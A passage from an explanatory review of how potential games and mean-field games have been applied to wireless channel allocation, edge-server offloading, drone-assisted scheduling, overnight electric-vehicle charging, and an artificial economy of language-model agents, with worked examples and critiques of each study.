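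Singh and Brown also computed guarantees for w(k) = k^d with d between 0 and 1, where each additional user adds less than the one before but still adds something. Payoff rules designed for full observation stayed close to the best possible guarantee when some agents could no longer observe the others. With d = 0.75, the guarantee remained above 1/2 even when no agent could observe any other. Guarantees were also higher when the remaining agents could still observe those that could not observe them. Singh and Brown have not proved this pattern in general. It concerns the worst game on each network, so it is compatible with the example from Collins and colleagues in which one additional report lowers the total in a particular game from 3 to 2.4.

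## What has been found when these methods were applied to real allocation problems?

Engineers have used potential games and mean-field games to allocate radio channels, edge servers and vehicle charging, and one recent study looked for mean-field behaviour in a population of language-model agents. The engineering studies tested their methods in simulation, and the language-model study put real models in an artificial economy, so none was a deployment. The theorems also tend to cover simpler systems than the ones tested.

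### Radio channels and power

*A Potential Game for Power and Frequency Allocation in Large-Scale Wireless Networks* (Ellingsæter, Skjegstad and Maseng, 2012) simulates 305 wireless access points that share 13 channels. Each access point picks one channel and the lowest power, up to 100 milliwatts, that makes its signal strong enough relative to noise and interference. Maximising the number of access points that reach their target is NP-hard, so the game uses a simpler payoff, which is the negative of the sum of the interference an access point receives and the interference it causes to the neighbours it knows about.

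If every access point has information about all the others, this game has an exact potential equal to minus the total interference in the network. When one access point changes channel, total interference changes only through the interference it receives and the interference it causes, which are the two terms in its payoff.

However, it is impractical for each access point to know the signal loss to 304 others. Ellingsæter and colleagues show that the game still has a generalised ordinal potential if each access point knows its nearest neighbours, out to the distance at which those neighbours together occupy every channel. In the simulations, access points found their neighbours through a peer-to-peer protocol, and the game converged once they had enough information.

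The exact potential measures the effect of one player's choice while everyone else's power stays fixed. In operation, a newcomer to a channel may force an access point already there to raise its power to keep its signal usable. This step lowers the access point's payoff and increases total interference, so the usual argument that every step raises the potential does not apply to it.

Access points need much less information if they all transmit at the same fixed power and have the same coverage radius. Any two on the same channel then interfere with each other equally, so an access point that picks the channel where it receives the least interference also causes the least. The game then has an exact potential, and access points need no information about their neighbours.

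Ortín, Gállego and Canales (2025), in *Joint Cell Selection and Resource Allocation Games with Backhaul Constraints*, deal with the information problem by running the game on a central computer. The computer assigns each user an access node, channels and transmission power, subject to the limited capacity of the nodes' links to the core network. The aim is to maximise the sum of ln(1 + cᵢ), where cᵢ is the data rate of user i. This objective favours users with low rates. Every player's payoff is the whole sum, so the sum is an exact potential. The drawback is that evaluating any choice requires data about all users.

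A player can be defined either as a user that picks a node and a power level for every channel at once, or as a combination of user, node and channel that picks only one power level. With 20 users, the upper bound on the number of rate calculations per round is about 184 million under the first definition and 314,000 under the second. Both versions needed a similar number of rounds and reached nearly the same utility.

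Small players can get stuck, though. To move a user from one node to another, the players for the old node must stop transmitting and those for the new node must start, but it may be that none of them gains by changing alone. Borowski and Marden's three-resource example has the same obstacle. Ortín and colleagues avoid it by testing the switch for the whole group and keeping it if total utility rises. Each change still raises the potential, so the process must end.

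Ortín and colleagues ran their main simulations with four nodes and 4 to 20 users, using 1,000 random layouts. To compare the game with the true optimum, they had to shrink the problem to three channels and two power levels, because the exact method (branch and bound) is too slow for larger problems. The game's average utility over 100 layouts was very close to the optimum. The theory does not guarantee a result this good, since the game could also have stopped at a poor equilibrium.

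These results provide little information about large networks. The bound on work per round grows with the square of the number of users, because each user's turn can require recalculating everyone's rate. With 2,000 users instead of 20, and everything else unchanged, the bound would be 10,000 times higher.

### Offloading to a shared pool of servers

An edge server is a computer close to its users, for example at a mobile base station. *Optimal Offloading Strategies for Edge-Computing via Mean-Field Games and Control* (Cui, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2022) models devices that each compute a task locally or send it to a pool of edge servers. The pool divides its processing power equally among the tasks it receives, so a task's time there is proportional to its size and to the number of tasks.

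One of their examples has three types of device. If a share s of all devices offload, the times are as follows:

| | Light task | Medium task | Heavy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of devices | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Time to compute locally | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time to offload | 0.05 + 2s | 0.15 + 4s | 0.25 + 6s |
| Share that offload at equilibrium | 100% | about 65% | 0% |

At equilibrium, s is 0.4625. Devices with medium tasks then take 2 whether or not they offload, those with light tasks save 0.025 by offloading, and those with heavy tasks would lose 0.025.

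At this equilibrium, the servers barely reduce the average time, from 2.2 with no offloading to 2.195. Under the same formulas, the best plan reduces it to 1.885 by offloading only heavy tasks, from about 57% of the devices that have them. Selfish devices with light tasks crowd out heavy tasks because a light task takes up as much of the pool's power as a heavy one. Cui and colleagues also formulate the planner's problem as mean-field control and solve it numerically.

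The mean-field strategy is provably an approximate equilibrium whose error goes to zero as the number of devices N grows, but the theorem gives no rate. The approximation was reported to be accurate in simulations of systems with dozens of devices. This is consistent with a direct calculation for the example with 50 devices, where one with a medium task could save about 0.028 out of a total time of about 2 by always computing locally.

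The theorem requires the pool's power to grow in proportion to N, since otherwise offloading becomes pointless in the limit. It also covers only the one-shot game. Cui and colleagues solve a more realistic version, in which tasks keep arriving, but leave proving guarantees for it to future work.

The computation needed to solve the mean-field problem depends on the number of device types, not on N. This particular finite game is also easy to solve, although Cui and colleagues cite the general difficulty of computing Nash equilibria as a reason for using the mean-field approach. Dividing each device's time by the size of its task makes all offloaders add equally to congestion, so the game has a weighted potential, and sorting the devices is enough to find a pure equilibrium.

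Each device has a limit on how many offloaders, including itself, it will tolerate before computing locally is faster. With 100 devices, the limits are 47.5 for light tasks, 46.25 for medium ones and about 45.8 for heavy ones. Admitting devices from the highest limit down, and stopping when the total would exceed the next device's limit, lets in all 20 light tasks and 26 of the 40 medium ones, again 65%. Sorting N devices takes on the order of N log N operations, but someone has to collect every device's limit, whereas a device can apply the mean-field strategy using only its own data. The planner's problem for a finite number of devices is hard because it is a knapsack problem.

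### Schedulers with designed payoffs

Two recent schedulers use exact potentials for more detailed models of edge systems. *STEPS* (Qi, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) starts from requests in ordinary language, such as a user's remark that their phone is low on power. A small language model converts each request into requirements for delay, energy, price and trustworthiness. The device then chooses whether to compute locally or on a server, which server to use, and how much processing power and bandwidth to request.

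Each device's cost is its own service loss plus the increase it causes in its server's congestion penalty. This is the marginal-contribution rule again, with costs in place of welfare, so the sum of all losses and penalties is an exact potential. The devices take turns choosing best responses until a full round passes in which none changes its choice.

The penalty discourages overload, but devices can still request more than a server has. In the tests, the penalty applies only once requests exceed the server's capacity. The platform then cuts all requests at that server by the same proportion. The proofs of equilibrium and convergence apply to the requests before this cut. After it, a device may have done better by requesting more, since a larger request would have brought a larger share.

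The simulations increased the number of devices and servers together:

| Devices | Servers | Average rounds | Choices evaluated per time slot, at most about | Requests cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.2 | 2,300 | 4% |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 15,000 | 7% |
| 200 | 8 | 5.5 | 83,000 | 11% |
| 300 | 12 | 7.2 | 239,000 | 15% |

The rounds and cuts were measured. The number of evaluated choices is calculated by multiplying the average number of rounds by the number of devices and the number of options per device (nine packages at each server plus three local settings). With six times as many devices, the number of evaluations grows about a hundredfold, because the numbers of servers and rounds also increase. The paper's formula for the work is linear in the number of devices only if the numbers of servers and rounds stay fixed.

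Qi and colleagues also plot the measured running time, which rises with the size of the system and is higher than for the competing methods. This time excludes the language model, which takes about 0.9 seconds to interpret a request it has not seen before. Although the cuts are frequent, they lowered the average fulfilment score by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 300 devices.

A further simulation placed four servers at real locations in Melbourne, with 100 simulated devices. The scheduler scored 0.932 for fulfilment (with unserved requests counted as zero), against 0.907 for a greedy heuristic and 0.906 for a scheduler based on reinforcement learning. The game probably accounts for only a small part of this advantage, because a simpler scheduler that also used best responses in a potential game, but neither rejected uncertain requests nor added safety margins, scored 0.912.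 A version that received the users' exact numerical requirements scored 0.936.

The language model is another source of error. It identified all four requirements correctly in only 73% of 180 clear test requests. When it mistook high sensitivity to delay for low, the place of execution changed in about a third of cases. An exact potential doesn't help with this, because the devices are then in equilibrium for payoffs that differ from their users' actual ones.

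Many of the same researchers designed a scheduler for human users and machines that can draw on extra computing power from drones. *FUSION* (Qi, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning stage that forecasts demand and sends vehicles carrying drones to overloaded servers. Users then choose between their own device and the servers or drones within reach, in a game with an exact potential.

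The potential function is defined for payoffs that the designers changed. A user's actual delay at a server is proportional to the size of their task, but the congestion term in the redesigned payoff does not depend on task size. Suppose four users with equal weight share a server of speed 1, and a fifth has a task of size 2 that would take 6 units of time on their own device. Suppose also that each unit of time is worth 1 and there are no prices or other costs. The task would take 2 × 5 = 10 units on the server, so the user would do better to run it locally. But the redesigned payoff for using the server is the 6 units of local time saved minus the integral of the load from 4 to 5, or 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Because this payoff is positive, the algorithm sends the task to the server, where it takes 4 units longer than it would on the user's device.

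Redesigning the payoffs is acceptable if the users' devices follow the algorithm, but not if users can choose their own actions. The redesign was unnecessary for the human users' delays alone, because delay is proportional to load and the original payoffs therefore have a weighted potential as long as each user has the same weight at every server. Machines complicate this because their payoff from finishing on time stops falling once they miss the deadline.

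The simulations used between 8 and 16 servers, and either 160 users with 5 vehicles or 800 users with 35 vehicles. They represented changes in computing demand with real electricity-consumption records. The full method achieved higher social welfare than four reduced versions, including one that replaced the game with random assignment. But the online part of this welfare measure is the game's potential without the payments, rather than the sum of users' actual delays, so it favours methods that maximise the potential. For example, if all users are identical and tasks, weights and the value of time all equal 1, n users on a server of speed f have a total delay of n²/f, but the measure subtracts only n²/(2f).

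Qi and colleagues also compared the game with three reinforcement-learning schedulers. The game did better on welfare and timely service, while the learned schedulers served a larger share of requests, used less energy and ran faster.

Unlike the scheduler for ordinary-language requests, this one enforces a hard limit of six to eight users per server. Users can move only to a server with a free place, so the equilibrium condition excludes moves to full servers. A user who gains little from a place may therefore keep it even when another user would benefit more from it, as in games where agents share a capacity limit.

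### Charging electric vehicles overnight

The vehicle-charging example of Grammatico and colleagues builds on *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (2013) by Ma, Callaway and Hiskens. The resource is overnight generating capacity, and the benchmark is a charging plan that minimises generation costs by filling the night-time dip in demand. They proved that a unique equilibrium exists that nearly achieves this, and that their procedure converges to it in the limit of an infinite population. They tested finite populations in numerical examples.

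A small example shows why the equilibrium comes so close. Suppose other demand d over four hours is 6, 3, 2 and 3 kilowatts per vehicle, and each vehicle needs 4 kilowatt-hours. The price is again 2c(z + d), where z is the average charging rate, and δ again weights the penalty for departing from the average schedule. At equilibrium, identical vehicles all follow the average schedule, so the penalty is zero and they charge only in the cheapest hours. They charge at 0, 1, 2 and 1 kilowatts, which brings total demand to 4 kilowatts per vehicle in each of the last three hours.

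This is also the cheapest plan for the system. If the total cost is c(z + d)², the price equals the marginal cost of generation and works like the toll in a road game. In the server pool of Cui and colleagues, nobody is charged for the delay they cause, and the equilibrium is far from the best plan.

The penalty matters when vehicles need different amounts of energy. Suppose half need 2 kilowatt-hours and half need 6. If δ is at most 3c, the second group charges faster in the same three hours, and total demand in those hours stays level. If δ is larger, that group also starts charging in the expensive first hour, because this brings its schedule closer to the average. Grammatico and colleagues guarantee convergence with full steps only if δ is above c/2, so in this example any value between c/2 and 3c gives both convergence and the cheapest plan.

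### Language-model agents

Mean-field models of a population often assume that its average behaviour responds smoothly to incentives. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested one such prediction, a scaling law for the average response, on 20 agents all running on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Qian pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before the runs. The experiment did not test whether the agents reach a mean-field equilibrium.

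The agents repeatedly chose among a row of 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. A reward rose steadily from zero at place 0 to a peak of 12g at place 12, then fell. Place 0 was the target, and choosing it gave a bonus of γ. Agents also received a reward of 1 for sharing a place with their neighbours. The law predicts that the population's average distance from the target is proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions.

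Qian tried three values of g and three of γ, with eight runs for each combination. The test required a fitted power between 0.6 and 1.4 for g and between −1.4 and −0.6 for γ, and the fit had to explain at least 70% of the variance. The law applies only if the agents stay spread out, so a combination counted only if V was at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents spread evenly. At least six of the nine combinations had to meet this condition and a few others.

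None did. V never exceeded 4.85 in any of the 72 runs, and its median was zero. The verdict was therefore that the experiment could not test the law, not that the law was false. The average distances from the target were:

| | g = 0.25 (peak reward 3) | g = 0.7 (peak reward 8.4) | g = 2 (peak reward 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| γ = 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| γ = 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

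Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round. Otherwise they usually gathered at or near the peak. Near the boundary, the outcome could differ between runs. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, seven runs ended 10 or more places from the target and one ended almost on it.

Best responses predict most of this pattern. Without the payment for sharing a place, an agent's best choice is the target if γ is above 12g and the peak if γ is below 12g. With the payment, a group can stay together slightly away from the peak. The result is therefore a problem for models that assume a smooth response, but not for equilibrium models in general.

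Qian also changed each incentive by 0.5, starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7. Raising the bonus did not bring the agents to the target, but lowering g did so in all eight runs. Lowering g cut the peak reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4, whereas the bonus rose by only 0.5 and stayed below the peak reward. The comparison, which Qian labels exploratory, therefore does not show that bonuses are ineffective.

In an earlier version of the experiment, agents running on a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed almost evenly spread whatever the incentives were, with V between about 18 and 21. In terms of log-linear learning, the small model behaved as if its sensitivity β were close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.8 as if β were very high. The scaling law requires agents somewhere in between, who respond to incentives but vary their choices enough to stay spread out.
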